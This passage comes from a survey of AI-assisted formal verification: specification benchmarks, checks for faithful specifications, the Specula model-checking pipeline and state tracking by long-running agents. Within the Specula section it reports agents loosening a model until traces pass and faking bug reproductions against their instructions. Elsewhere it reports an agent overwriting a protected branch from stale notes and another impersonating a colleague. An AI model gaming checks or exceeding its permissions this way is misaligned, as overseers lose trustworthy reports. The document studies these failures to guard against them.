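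| MBPP-Rust (208 problems) | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 | 11.48% |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part (687 problems) | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 | 14.82% |

These failures could have come from weak specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, faulty tests, or programs that exceeded a time limit. Vempaty and colleagues didn't determine how many failures each caused, so the percentages don't measure how often the specifications were wrong.

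A more direct method is to test the specification itself. For this, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, built Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition into a small program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They run this program on positive tests, which pair an input with the correct output and should be accepted, and negative tests, which pair an input with a wrong output and should be rejected.

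For the weak version of MaxCorrect, the input [5, 3, 7] with output 0 is a negative test. The predicate accepts it, which shows that the predicate is incomplete. The input [-3, -1] with output -1 is a positive test, and the predicate wrongly rejects it.

The negative tests come mainly from running programs with deliberate bugs, and the rest from altering correct outputs. A typical problem has about 2,600 negative tests. Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest's specifications, which people had already reviewed. One of them, for a task that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted [-9, -8], although -1 is the only negative value the task allows. Post2Exe can translate 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. The others, such as those about infinitely many values, need manual review.

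Even a perfect postcondition is useless if the precondition excludes the inputs that matter. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification that scores 100% on both kinds of test but accepts none of the required inputs. VeriContest therefore checks preconditions separately, by trying to prove that the generated precondition is equivalent to the reference one.

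Vempaty and colleagues applied the VeriContest checks to the 1,316 programs that their pipeline had fully verified and that had also passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed the checks. The other 781 are mostly probably correct, since they gave the right answer on every test, but their specifications differed from the reference in the precondition or the postcondition. Hidden tests could not detect these differences because they check only the program's output.

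### Code, specifications and proofs scored separately

The specification, code and proof were all correct in 535 attempts, giving the pipeline an end-to-end success rate of 7.79%. Errors in any of the three can lower an end-to-end rate, so benchmarks now also score each one separately.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) did this for 189 short programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3, the best language model at the time, wrote correct code for 72.6% and a correct specification for 52.3%, but when given both, it could prove only 4.9%. In May 2026, *VeriContest* did the same for 1,006 competition problems in Rust, using the verifier Verus. GPT-5.5 had almost mastered writing the code but still proved only 13.8%.

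Proofs have since improved enormously:

| Benchmark | System | Code | Specification | Proof, given the other two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | o3 (2025) | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| VERINA | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (November 2026) | – | – | 99.5% | – |
| VeriContest | GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| VeriContest | Claude Opus 5.5, proofs in Lean (October 2026) | – | – | 100% | – |

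Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), who run a free proving service for researchers, report the new VERINA result in *Eureka*. The service proved 188 of the 189 tasks at an average cost of about six cents, and proved that the last one was false as stated because its precondition was incomplete. On another benchmark, AlgoVeri, the service received only the specification and had to write the program too. It succeeded on all 77 tasks.

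In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated VeriContest's programs and specifications into Lean, where Opus 5.5 proved all of them. A typical proof took about three minutes and cost $1.20. The result depends on the translated specifications meaning the same as the originals. The researchers confirmed this with test suites for 658 of the 1,007 problems and relied on reviews, partly of samples, for the rest.

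The old and new figures aren't directly comparable, because o3 and GPT-5.5 had one attempt, while the newer systems could read the checker's errors and try again. On a sample of 200 VeriContest problems, ten rounds of such repair raised GPT-5.5's proof rate from 14.5% to 48.5%, whereas ten independent attempts reached only 20.5%. The models have also improved. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and had it write proofs for Verus, as the benchmark intends. The model proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs had been public since May, so it may have seen some of them in training.

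Larger programs are still difficult. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on writing and proving whole repositories in Lean from given specifications, and the best configuration fully solved 27 of 43. The strongest agent satisfied more than 80% of the individual specifications, but had more trouble finding invariants that several parts of a repository share and keeping the repository consistent.

None of these newer results covers writing the specification. The most recent figure for the full VeriContest task is 7.79%, which Vempaty and colleagues reached on the LeetCode part using the older Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scored 5.51% on the same part, but with a single attempt and no repair.

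Errors in a benchmark can also cause low end-to-end scores. In *CLEVER*, a set of 161 Lean tasks adapted from HumanEval, an agent must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference. The original evaluation recorded one end-to-end success. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports 59 with newer agents. It also identifies errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, all of which CLEVER's creators confirmed. An agent that specified one of these tasks correctly could not prove its specification equivalent to the faulty reference, so the benchmark counted it as a failure.

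## Can agents write faithful specifications? Verus-SpecGym

In the best of those proof results, the agent received a finished specification and only had to satisfy it. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write the specification themselves. Its benchmark has 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The agent reads each problem in ordinary language. Instead of writing a program, it writes a precondition that describes the valid inputs and a postcondition that describes the correct outputs, both in the notation of Verus, the program verifier for Rust.

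### How the benchmark judges a specification

A specification amounts to a set of allowed pairs, each made up of an input and an output. It is faithful if this set is identical to the one the problem describes. Most problems allow far too many pairs to compare one by one, so Agarwal and colleagues try each specification on four kinds of test case:

| Test case | Faithful answer | What a wrong answer leads to |
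|---|---|---|
| Valid input | the precondition accepts it | the proof doesn't cover this input, so a program that fails on it can still pass |
| Invalid input | the precondition rejects it | Verus may refuse a correct program that relies on the missing condition |
| Correct output | the postcondition accepts it | Verus refuses a correct program that returns it |
| Wrong output | the postcondition rejects it | Verus may accept a program that returns it |

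A specification passes only if it gives the right answer on every case. The median problem has about 97 valid inputs, 12 invalid inputs, 93 correct outputs and 29 wrong outputs.

Agarwal and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it accepts no wrong outputs and "complete" if it rejects no correct ones. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round. It is clearer to call a postcondition too weak if it accepts wrong outputs and too strong if it rejects correct ones.

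The valid inputs and correct outputs come mostly from the contests' official tests. Invalid inputs and wrong outputs are harder to find, so the benchmark takes them from Codeforces "hacks", in which a contestant submits an input meant to break a rival's program. If the site rejects the input for violating the problem's rules, it becomes an invalid-input case. Otherwise the rival's program runs on it, and if the output is wrong, the input and output together become a wrong-output case.

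A Verus specification is a logical formula, which a computer can't normally run. Verus first tries to prove that the formula accepts or rejects the case. If neither proof succeeds, a translator turns the formula into ordinary Rust code and runs it. For example, "for every position i" becomes a loop.

### A worked example: sorting a list

Suppose the task is to sort a list of whole numbers in ascending order. Any list is a valid input, so only the postcondition matters. In slightly simplified Verus notation, it is:

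```
spec fn post_spec(input: Seq<i64>, output: Seq<i64>) -> bool {
    &&& forall |i: int, j: int|
            0 <= i < j < output.len() ==> output[i] <= output[j]
    &&& output.to_multiset() == input.to_multiset()
}
```

The first condition is that the output is ordered. A specification with only this condition would accept a program that always returns an empty list, since an empty list has no elements out of order. The second condition rules out that program by requiring the output to have the same multiset of elements as the input, meaning the same elements with the same counts.

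Two weaker repairs look almost as good. The table shows which possible outputs each of four versions of the postcondition accepts for the input [2, 1, 2].

| Output | Ordered | Ordered, same elements | Ordered, same elements, same length | Ordered, same counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 2] (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [] | **accepts** | rejects | rejects | rejects |
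| [1, 2] | **accepts** | **accepts** | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 1, 2] | **accepts** | **accepts** | **accepts** | rejects |

All four versions accept the correct output, so only wrong outputs can distinguish them. To expose a flawed version, a test suite must include a wrong output that the version accepts. The third version would pass a suite that contained [] and [1, 2] but not [1, 1, 2].

The last version allows exactly one output for each input, because two ordered lists with the same counts are identical. But tests can't show that this output is the one the user wanted. If the program sorts customer orders by date, for example, the postcondition doesn't specify which of two orders from the same day comes first. If the user expects them to stay in their original sequence, a test will reveal the omission only if its author thought of that case.

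### How well the agents did

Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. The table's middle column gives the share of problems on which the agent's specification passed every test. The last column counts only the tests that a specification should accept.

| Model | All tests | Valid inputs and correct outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
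| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The last three models have open weights, and many of their specifications didn't compile, so their scores partly reflect trouble with Verus notation. GPT-5.3-Codex instead lost 19 percentage points on the cases that a specification should reject, which means its specifications were often too weak.

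The agents could test their drafts as often as they liked, but only on three sample cases, all of which a correct specification should accept. A postcondition that is always true would therefore pass. Agarwal and colleagues didn't run the agents without this check, so its effect is unknown. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 75.6% of the problems at least once in three runs but only 34.8% in all three, so repeated attempts would help if there were a way to identify the good ones.

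Misunderstanding the problem explains few of the failures. GPT-5.3-Codex also wrote a Python program for each of 187 problems it had specified incorrectly, and 153 of the programs (82%) were correct. Its greater experience with Python may explain part of the difference, since 54 of its 245 wrong specifications did not compile.

All six models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Proof-writing scores rose very quickly after May, so current models may well write better specifications too.

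### What the agents got wrong

Several of the weak postconditions replaced the real requirement with an easier one. One problem requires pairs of numbers whose only common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6.

Another problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a function to compare these values but never used it. In one test, its specification accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle (P²/S ≈ 17.1) although the available sticks could form a 1 by 1 square (P²/S = 16).

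Other specifications left out a guarantee about the input. In a problem about n rectangles, the statement guarantees that some point lies in at least n − 1 of them, and the program has to find such a point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each rectangle's coordinates but omitted this guarantee. Without it, some inputs have no answer, so no program could satisfy the specification.

### Judging a specification without contest tests

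Ordinary software projects have no archive of hacks. The simplest substitute is to ask a language model whether the specification matches the request. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications this way, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed the tests and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed.

**Mutation.** Like some of VeriContest's negative tests, Lahiri's method uses altered outputs. It needs only a few correct examples, whose outputs it alters, and it measures the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. That share depends on how the outputs are altered. In the sorting example, changing [1, 2, 2] to [1, 5, 2] breaks the order, so even the weakest postcondition rejects it. Deleting an element keeps the order, so the weakest postcondition wrongly accepts the result. Lahiri therefore argues that the changes should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems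 actually make.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that used deliberately buggy programs instead. GPT-5 wrote specifications for simple Python tasks. Of the specifications that accepted the correct program, only 39.5% rejected every buggy version.

**Comparison with a reference** works if the reference is right, as in Planetarium. Sosso and colleagues traced many of the errors in CLEVER's references to peculiarities of Lean (subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers), but 21 of the 80 faulty references came from misreading the problem. In an example from Nair and colleagues, a misplaced condition makes the reference for a triangle's area accept any result unless the base is zero, so 999 would count as correct for a triangle with base 2 and height 3.

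Nair and colleagues also tried automatic comparisons on 350 Lean tasks, using specifications written by GPT-5.6. One generated specification required a function to return x + y, while the reference required the result minus x minus y to be zero. These mean the same, but the search for a proof of equivalence failed, so a failed search doesn't show that a specification is wrong. A low similarity score doesn't show this either, since a correct specification of the integer square root scored only 0.435 out of 1 for similarity to its reference.

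*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs neither examples nor a reference. The check calls a function twice with the same input, and the verifier tries to prove from the specification alone that the two results are equal. If a sorting function's postcondition says only that the output is ordered, the proof fails, because one call could return [] and the other [1, 2, 2]. If the postcondition also requires each value to appear as often in the output as in the input, the proof succeeds. The check doesn't show whether the single permitted result is correct, and it would raise a false alarm on a task with several correct answers, such as the stick problem when two rectangles tie.

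SpecAgent writes specifications for existing C code. Separate agents plan the specifications, write them, repair those the verifier rejects, and criticize those it accepts but that may be too weak. On 50 programs from 14 repositories, 96.8% of the specifications SpecAgent wrote with DeepSeek-V4 were correct, and they covered 89.0% of the properties in the reference specifications. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 reached 96.1% correctness and 82.4% coverage.

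The experiment also gives some idea of how much an agent gains by testing its own specifications for weakness. Adding the critic, which can use the double-call check, raised coverage from 82.1% to 89.0% with DeepSeek-V4 and from 76.2% to 82.8% with GPT-5. Ma and colleagues didn't measure how much of this gain came from the check and how much from the critic's own reading. "Correct" here means that the specification agrees with the code, so if the code has a bug, SpecAgent's specification may describe the bug as intended behaviour.

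### Agreement between translations

A model can also formalize the same request many times and keep the most common result, but Dai and colleagues show that this can select a shared mistake. Their example task is to return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 specifications from Qwen3.6-Flash, only five were correct, while eight made the same mistake of always allowing −1. Taking the most common result would select a specification with this mistake, which would accept a program that returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] instead of 1.

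Their remedy is to make the model express the request in two artificial languages. A program builds both languages from fragments of the model's earlier attempts, but cuts the fragments differently for each, so that the model can't write a formula with the same structure in both. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. In tests with two small models, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on HumanEval+ and by 42.9% on the harder LiveCodeBench, compared with the best alternative. Ambiguity in the request sometimes causes the two versions to disagree.

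In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model translate a formula back into ordinary language and formalize the result again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this on Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. By a separate measure, the meaning drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in rules that failed the check as in rules that passed.

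The model might translate the weak sorting postcondition into English as "return the list in ascending order", silently restoring the missing condition, as could happen with the stray "not" in VeriPlan. The second formula will then probably include the condition about counts, so the solver will find that the two formulas differ. If the model instead translates the postcondition accurately as "return any ordered list", the two formulas match and the check passes, but a careful reader can now see the mistake. The round trip is therefore most useful if a person also reads the English version.

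In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues study formalization at Amazon Web Services. According to *VERAFI* (2025), which builds on their work, their method turns policy descriptions into logical rules for an SMT solver and restates each rule in ordinary language. Amazon uses the method in the Automated Reasoning checks of its Bedrock service. Someone who knows the policy but not the notation can review the rules by reading the ordinary-language versions, much as VeriPlan's users do.

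### Asking the user

None of these methods can settle a request that has two reasonable meanings, because only the user knows which is right. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user might expect [1, 2, 3, 4], while another might want to drop every repeated number and get [1, 3, 4].

A system called TiCoder finds such cases by generating several candidate programs and looking for inputs on which they disagree. It shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output and asks whether the output is right. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and keeps approved examples as tests. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgments about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems. TiCoder can't find cases where all the candidates make the same mistake,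 because it looks for disagreements between them.

### Is a specification easier to check than the code?

Reading the specification instead of the program clearly works for sorting, because the same two conditions apply to every sorting algorithm, however long or complicated its code. Lahiri adds that one well-chosen invariant for a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

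But even short specifications are easy to get wrong, as the incomplete postconditions in VeriContest showed. In another set of specifications, automated tests found three that experts had graded wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

The opposing view is that most software isn't like sorting. A sorting specification is short because it describes the result without explaining how to produce it. A payroll program consists largely of rules about tax bands, overtime and holidays, and a full specification has to repeat them all. That specification could easily be as long as the program, and its author could misread the rules just as a programmer could.

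One Codeforces problem shows how a specification can turn into a second program. The task is to count the points with whole-number coordinates that lie in at least one of several circles. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a postcondition that cut the circles into horizontal strips, sorted the strips, merged those that overlapped and added up their lengths. This postcondition rejected the correct answer, 13, for a case with only two circles. Claude Opus 4.6 used the fact that the covered points at each x-coordinate form a single column, whose height depends only on the circle that reaches highest there. Its simpler specification passed every test but still had to calculate the answer.

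GPT-5.3-Codex's results also favour this view, since the model could usually write the program even where its specification was wrong. The results don't settle what is easier for people, though, and none of these studies compared how long developers take to review a specification and to review the code.

For ordinary software, a partial specification is often the better choice. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning informal requests into anything a computer can check, from a single test to a complete specification. Postconditions are one kind of partial specification, and those written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. In the payroll program, a verifier could prove the one-line rule that no deduction exceeds the employee's pay for every input, and tests could cover the tax bands.

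## Keeping track of state: Specula and model checking of system code

The payroll rule concerns a single calculation, so a verifier can prove it from the code of one function. Some failures depend on the order in which several programs or people act, and a checker can find them only by following how the state changes. This is hard because there may be too many states to search, the checker's formal model may differ from the real system, and the agent's record of what it has done may no longer match the world.

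### How the number of states explodes

Forty yes-or-no variables allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A checker examining a million states per second would need nearly 13 days to check them all. With ten more variables, it would need about 36 years.

A fixed plan of 40 actions avoids this problem because its single run from a known starting state passes through at most 41 states. Uncertain outcomes can double the number of possible states at every step. If nobody knows which of the 40 facts are true at the start, there are 1.1 trillion possible starting states.

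Concurrency, where several processes run at once, has a similar effect because their steps can mix in any order. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three can interleave in about 5.6 trillion. A model checker has fewer cases to examine than this, because it examines each state once even if many orders lead to it. Three such processes have 11³ = 1,331 combinations of positions, but ten have about 26 billion, and there can be more states still if different orders leave different values in shared data.

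### A race between two processes

Suppose that an agent reads the test result and then deploys the release, while a colleague may edit the configuration at any moment. Deploying copies the current files to the server, so later edits don't affect the live version. Here is this situation in TLA+, a language for modelling systems whose parts run at the same time:

```
VARIABLES step, testsPassed, seen, live

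Init   == /\ step = "check"
          /\ testsPassed = TRUE
          /\ seen = FALSE
          /\ live = "old"

Check  == /\ step = "check"
          /\ seen' = testsPassed
          /\ step' = "deploy"
          /\ UNCHANGED <<testsPassed, live>>

Deploy == /\ step = "deploy"
          /\ seen
          /\ live' = IF testsPassed THEN "tested" ELSE "untested"
          /\ step' = "done"
          /\ UNCHANGED <<testsPassed, seen>>

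Edit   == /\ testsPassed
          /\ testsPassed' = FALSE
          /\ UNCHANGED <<step, seen, live>>

Next   == Check \/ Deploy \/ Edit

Safe   == live # "untested"
```

`/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `#` means "is not equal to". A prime marks a variable's value after the action, so `seen' = testsPassed` copies the test result into the agent's memory. `Init` describes the starting state, and `Next` lists everything that can happen. `Safe` is the invariant that the live version is never untested.

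The model checker TLC starts from `Init`, applies every action that is possible there, and does the same for each new state it reaches. The four variables allow 36 combinations, but only eight are reachable. One of those eight violates `Safe`, and TLC prints the steps that lead to it. These are the possible orders:

| Order | What the agent saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check, Deploy, Edit | tests passed | tested version goes live |
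| Check, Edit, Deploy | tests passed | **untested version goes live** |
| Edit, Check | tests not passed | nothing goes live |

An ordinary test would probably miss this bug, because the edit has to happen between two consecutive steps to trigger it. One fix is to make checking and deploying a single action that nothing can interrupt. The formal model then has four reachable states, all of them safe.

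That result would be misleading if the real program still checked first and deployed later, because the formal model would hide the bug by merging the two steps. Splitting every operation into its smallest steps would avoid this mistake but make the number of states explode, so whoever writes the model has to choose which details matter.

### How Specula derives a formal model from code

Experts used to make these choices by hand. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, write that their own earlier TLA+ specifications of two real systems took months. Specula has coding agents do the work, in six stages:

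1. Agents read the code, its documentation and past bug reports, and propose invariants.
2. They write a TLA+ model that covers the behaviour those invariants depend on.
3. They compare the model with traces from the running code and repair any differences.
4. They derive smaller models, each for one risky scenario.
5. TLC searches these models for violations of the invariants.
6. For each violation, an agent tries to make the real program fail in the same way.

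The agents have to cite evidence for each invariant, because they tend to fall back on textbook rules that a system may break by design. For example, a database that keeps copies on several servers normally reports a write as committed only after most of them have saved it to disk. MongoDB can be set to report the write once most servers hold it in memory, which is faster. Specula found this decision in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant to match, avoiding the false alarms that the textbook version would have raised.

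The invariants also determine how detailed the model is. For a hash map, which stores values under keys, one invariant was that no entry ever disappears, so Specula modelled the individual slots and pointers. It left out the function that assigns keys to slots because no invariant depended on it.

The smaller models keep the search manageable. A model of how servers handle outdated reads can leave out crashes and replace a whole election among the servers with one action that picks a valid winner. Some searches are still huge. For one module of CometBFT, a system that keeps copies of an application consistent, TLC generated 1.9 billion states, of which only 393 million were distinct.

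### Comparing the formal model with real traces

To test whether the TLA+ model matches the code, the agents add logging to the program and run it. Each log entry records an action and the values of the relevant variables. TLC then checks the log against the model, one entry at a time. If the model doesn't permit the next entry, the model and the code differ.

In the release example, a log might contain Check, Edit and Deploy in that order. A model that merged checking and deploying into one step could not reproduce this log, so the comparison would expose the mistake. This would work only if an edit had happened between the check and the deployment while logging was on.

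An agent can also defeat this comparison by removing conditions from the model's actions until the model allows almost anything and every trace passes. One agent did something like this with the storage system Kudu, whose servers each keep a log of changes. It repaired the model by letting a server overwrite the end of its log without checking for a conflict. The model then matched the trace, but in the model a delayed message could now delete an entry that the servers had already committed.

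Specula closes this loophole by also checking the repaired model against the system's invariants. In the Kudu case, TLC found a state where two servers disagreed about a committed entry. The correct repair was to delete entries only if they conflict.

An invariant violation can also mean that the code has a bug or that the invariant is wrong, so the agent has to work out the cause. If it mistakes an error in the model for a bug in the code, it will fail to reproduce the bug. If it mistakes a real bug for an error in the model, it will change the model to forbid the buggy behaviour. Cheng and colleagues argue that the traces will then contradict the model. Traces can expose the mistake when the behaviour is common, but a rare race may not appear in any trace, and the agent could then hide a real bug.

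An agent asked to reproduce a violation could fake one by putting the program directly into a faulty state. Specula's instructions forbid this, along with calling private functions and changing the program's logic. The agent may only use the program normally, set up realistic conditions such as a crash, and insert pauses to force a particular order of events.

### What Specula found

Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems, 36 distributed across several machines and 12 concurrent within one. It found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. By publication, the researchers had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Model checking found 200 of the 249 bugs, and half of those appear only after at least nine steps. The agents noticed the other 49 while reading and modelling the code.

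One of the bugs was in libgomp, the library that lets programs compiled with GCC split work among threads. Threads that finish early wait at a barrier. If a certain kind of task finishes after all the other threads have started waiting, the library wakes a thread without marking that work remains. The thread goes back to sleep, and the program hangs forever. The bug had been there since 2021. Specula reproduced it reliably by adding a pause at the right point. The run, which also found a second bug, took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

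Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57. On five of the systems, the researchers also tried Claude Code without Specula and Specula with weaker language models:

| Setup | Language model | Real bugs | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | Opus 4.8 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools | Opus 4.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Specula | Opus 4.8 | 62 | 0 |
| Specula | Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 6 |
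| Specula | Haiku 4.5 | 0 | – |

Specula cost 5 to 37 times as much as Claude Code alone, and the experiment doesn't show what Claude Code would have found with the same budget. But the tools alone made little difference, which suggests that the repeated comparison with the code matters more than access to TLC.

The claim of no false alarms applies only to the final reports. Of the TLC violations that agents tried to reproduce across all 48 systems, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% were false alarms caused by errors in the model or the invariants. Reproduction filtered out these false alarms. A reproduced violation shows that the program can break the invariant, but this is a bug only if the invariant is right. The developers' 68 confirmations are therefore stronger evidence of real bugs than reproduction alone.

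How well the filter works also depends on the language model. With Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage. The agent correctly gave up on 33 of them, but it faked reproductions of the other six by putting illegal states into the running system, which its instructions prohibited. Opus 4.8 never did this. A safer design would enforce the ban with a program that inspects each test.

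A system can still have bugs when Specula finds none. TLC searches every run of a scenario up to some depth and then tries longer runs at random, so it can miss bugs that appear only in longer runs or outside the chosen scenarios. Over 99% of the invariants rule out bad states, and very few require that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer.

### How small errors add up over a long run

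An agent working on a long task also has to track state, such as which files it has changed and which tests have passed. Suppose each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting all t steps right is then pᵗ.

| Reliability per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Length of task with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
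| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

An improvement that looks tiny on a single step therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this ability separately from planning. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

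The error rate also rose during a run. To find out why, the researchers put wrong totals into the conversation history. They scored each addition separately, so that an old error didn't count as a new one, and found that the models made more new mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

In another test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. By the formula above, GPT-5's result works out to about 99.99% reliability per step. Both models are now old, and the task was artificial, with only one correct move at each step.

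In real work, mistakes are neither independent nor always fatal. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, using labels for where each run first went wrong. The table covers the paper's software engineering and computer terminal tasks.

| | Software engineering | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
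| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task still solved after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

Mistakes that follow other mistakes don't change the 37% success rate in the first table, because those runs have already gone wrong, but they do make recovery harder. Over 100 steps at 99% reliability, success would rise from 37% to 82% if agents rescued 72% of the runs with a mistake, but only to 49% if they rescued 19%.

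The software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, but they recovered more often because failing tests and error messages then revealed the problem. The terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but couldn't fix it. This is a good argument for running a checker during the task instead of only at the end.

Having a language model read the trace afterwards is a weaker substitute. On failed runs in *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 missed the decisive wrong step about half the time.

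### When the agent's record no longer matches the world

Agents keep notes about the system they work on, and these notes can become outdated. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose notes list a branch of the code as unprotected. The project has since protected the branch, but the agent relies on the old note and tries to overwrite the branch's history. In 100 real coding sessions, the researchers found 40 likely cases where an agent kept using outdated information and either failed the task, needed correction from the user, or made an unsafe change.

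*StateTape* (2026) points out that the agent's own actions can also make its notes false, as the configuration edit does in the release example.

The agent has often already seen evidence of the problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, mostly from two older multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the trace contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence.

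They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague a question through a company chat. The agent changed its own account name to the colleague's, sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply.

Current language models still struggle with conflicting information. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 600 computer tasks in which other agents may report outdated facts, such as that a deployment is healthy when the dashboard shows it failing. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 15 models, met about two thirds of a task's conditions on average, but it passed 28.7% of the tasks because passing requires meeting every condition. Stronger models usually looked at the dashboard instead of trusting the report. But even the best ones failed more than 58% of closing actions, such as releasing a lock so that others can use a file again.

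One remedy is to keep the record outside the language model. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) describes Ledger, an ordinary program that logs what a coding agent has read, changed and tried, and shows the agent an up-to-date summary before each action. Like Soteria's trace, this log doesn't record changes made by a colleague.

The agent has to check the system again to catch outside changes. StateWise checks only the notes that affect what the agent does next. Before an action with lasting effects, it changes or removes one note at a time and asks the agent to plan again. If the planned action changes, StateWise checks that note with read-only commands, or asks the developer if only they can know the answer. It then corrects the stored note so that later tasks don't repeat the mistake. On 150 test cases with deliberately corrupted notes, this raised the share of correct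 results from 38.7% to 93.3%.

### Checks that go out of date before the action

Rechecking a fact shortens the time in which it can change, but doesn't eliminate it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses the security term "time of check to time of use" for this weakness. The agent reads the state in one step and acts on it in a later one, assuming that nothing has changed in between. The race in the TLA+ example is one case. Agents are especially vulnerable because a language model may run for seconds or minutes between the two steps.

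*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different checks close the gap. The tests used a PostgreSQL database and 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting access. In most trials, a second process changed something just before the write. Reading the state again and then writing in a separate step led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. The researchers timed the changes to fall in the gap, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

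Three other checks happened as part of the write itself, so nothing could come between them. None of the three allowed an unsafe write in these trials, but they differed in how often they blocked a safe one:

| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked it |
|---|---|
| nothing in the whole system has changed | 100% |
| the record's version number is the same as before | 80% |
| the conditions for this action still hold | 0% |

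Checking the conditions looks best, but it protects only against hazards that someone has listed. When the researchers tried five unlisted hazards, the check missed all five. Comparing version numbers is cruder but needs no such list. STORM, the system described earlier for agents that share files, works similarly, and a false alarm there requires only another read and another attempt.

The version number should come from the software that runs the agent, not from the language model. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one in its input. Sometimes the wrong number matched the new version by chance, and an unsafe write went through.

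Snapshots give an agent a fixed copy of the data, so everything it reads comes from the same moment. The copy can still be out of date when the agent acts, so databases compare it with the current data before saving the agent's changes. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) found that this method has a gap when several agents work together, because databases don't make the comparison for operations that only read. If one agent reads an old test result and tells another that the tests passed, the second agent may deploy based on that result. Locking the data prevents this, but others must wait while the language model generates its output.

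**Transactions** group several actions so that they all take effect or none do. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents' tool calls. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until everything else has succeeded. If a booking fails, or if earlier work has changed something the agent relied on, Atomix cancels the bookings and discards the email.

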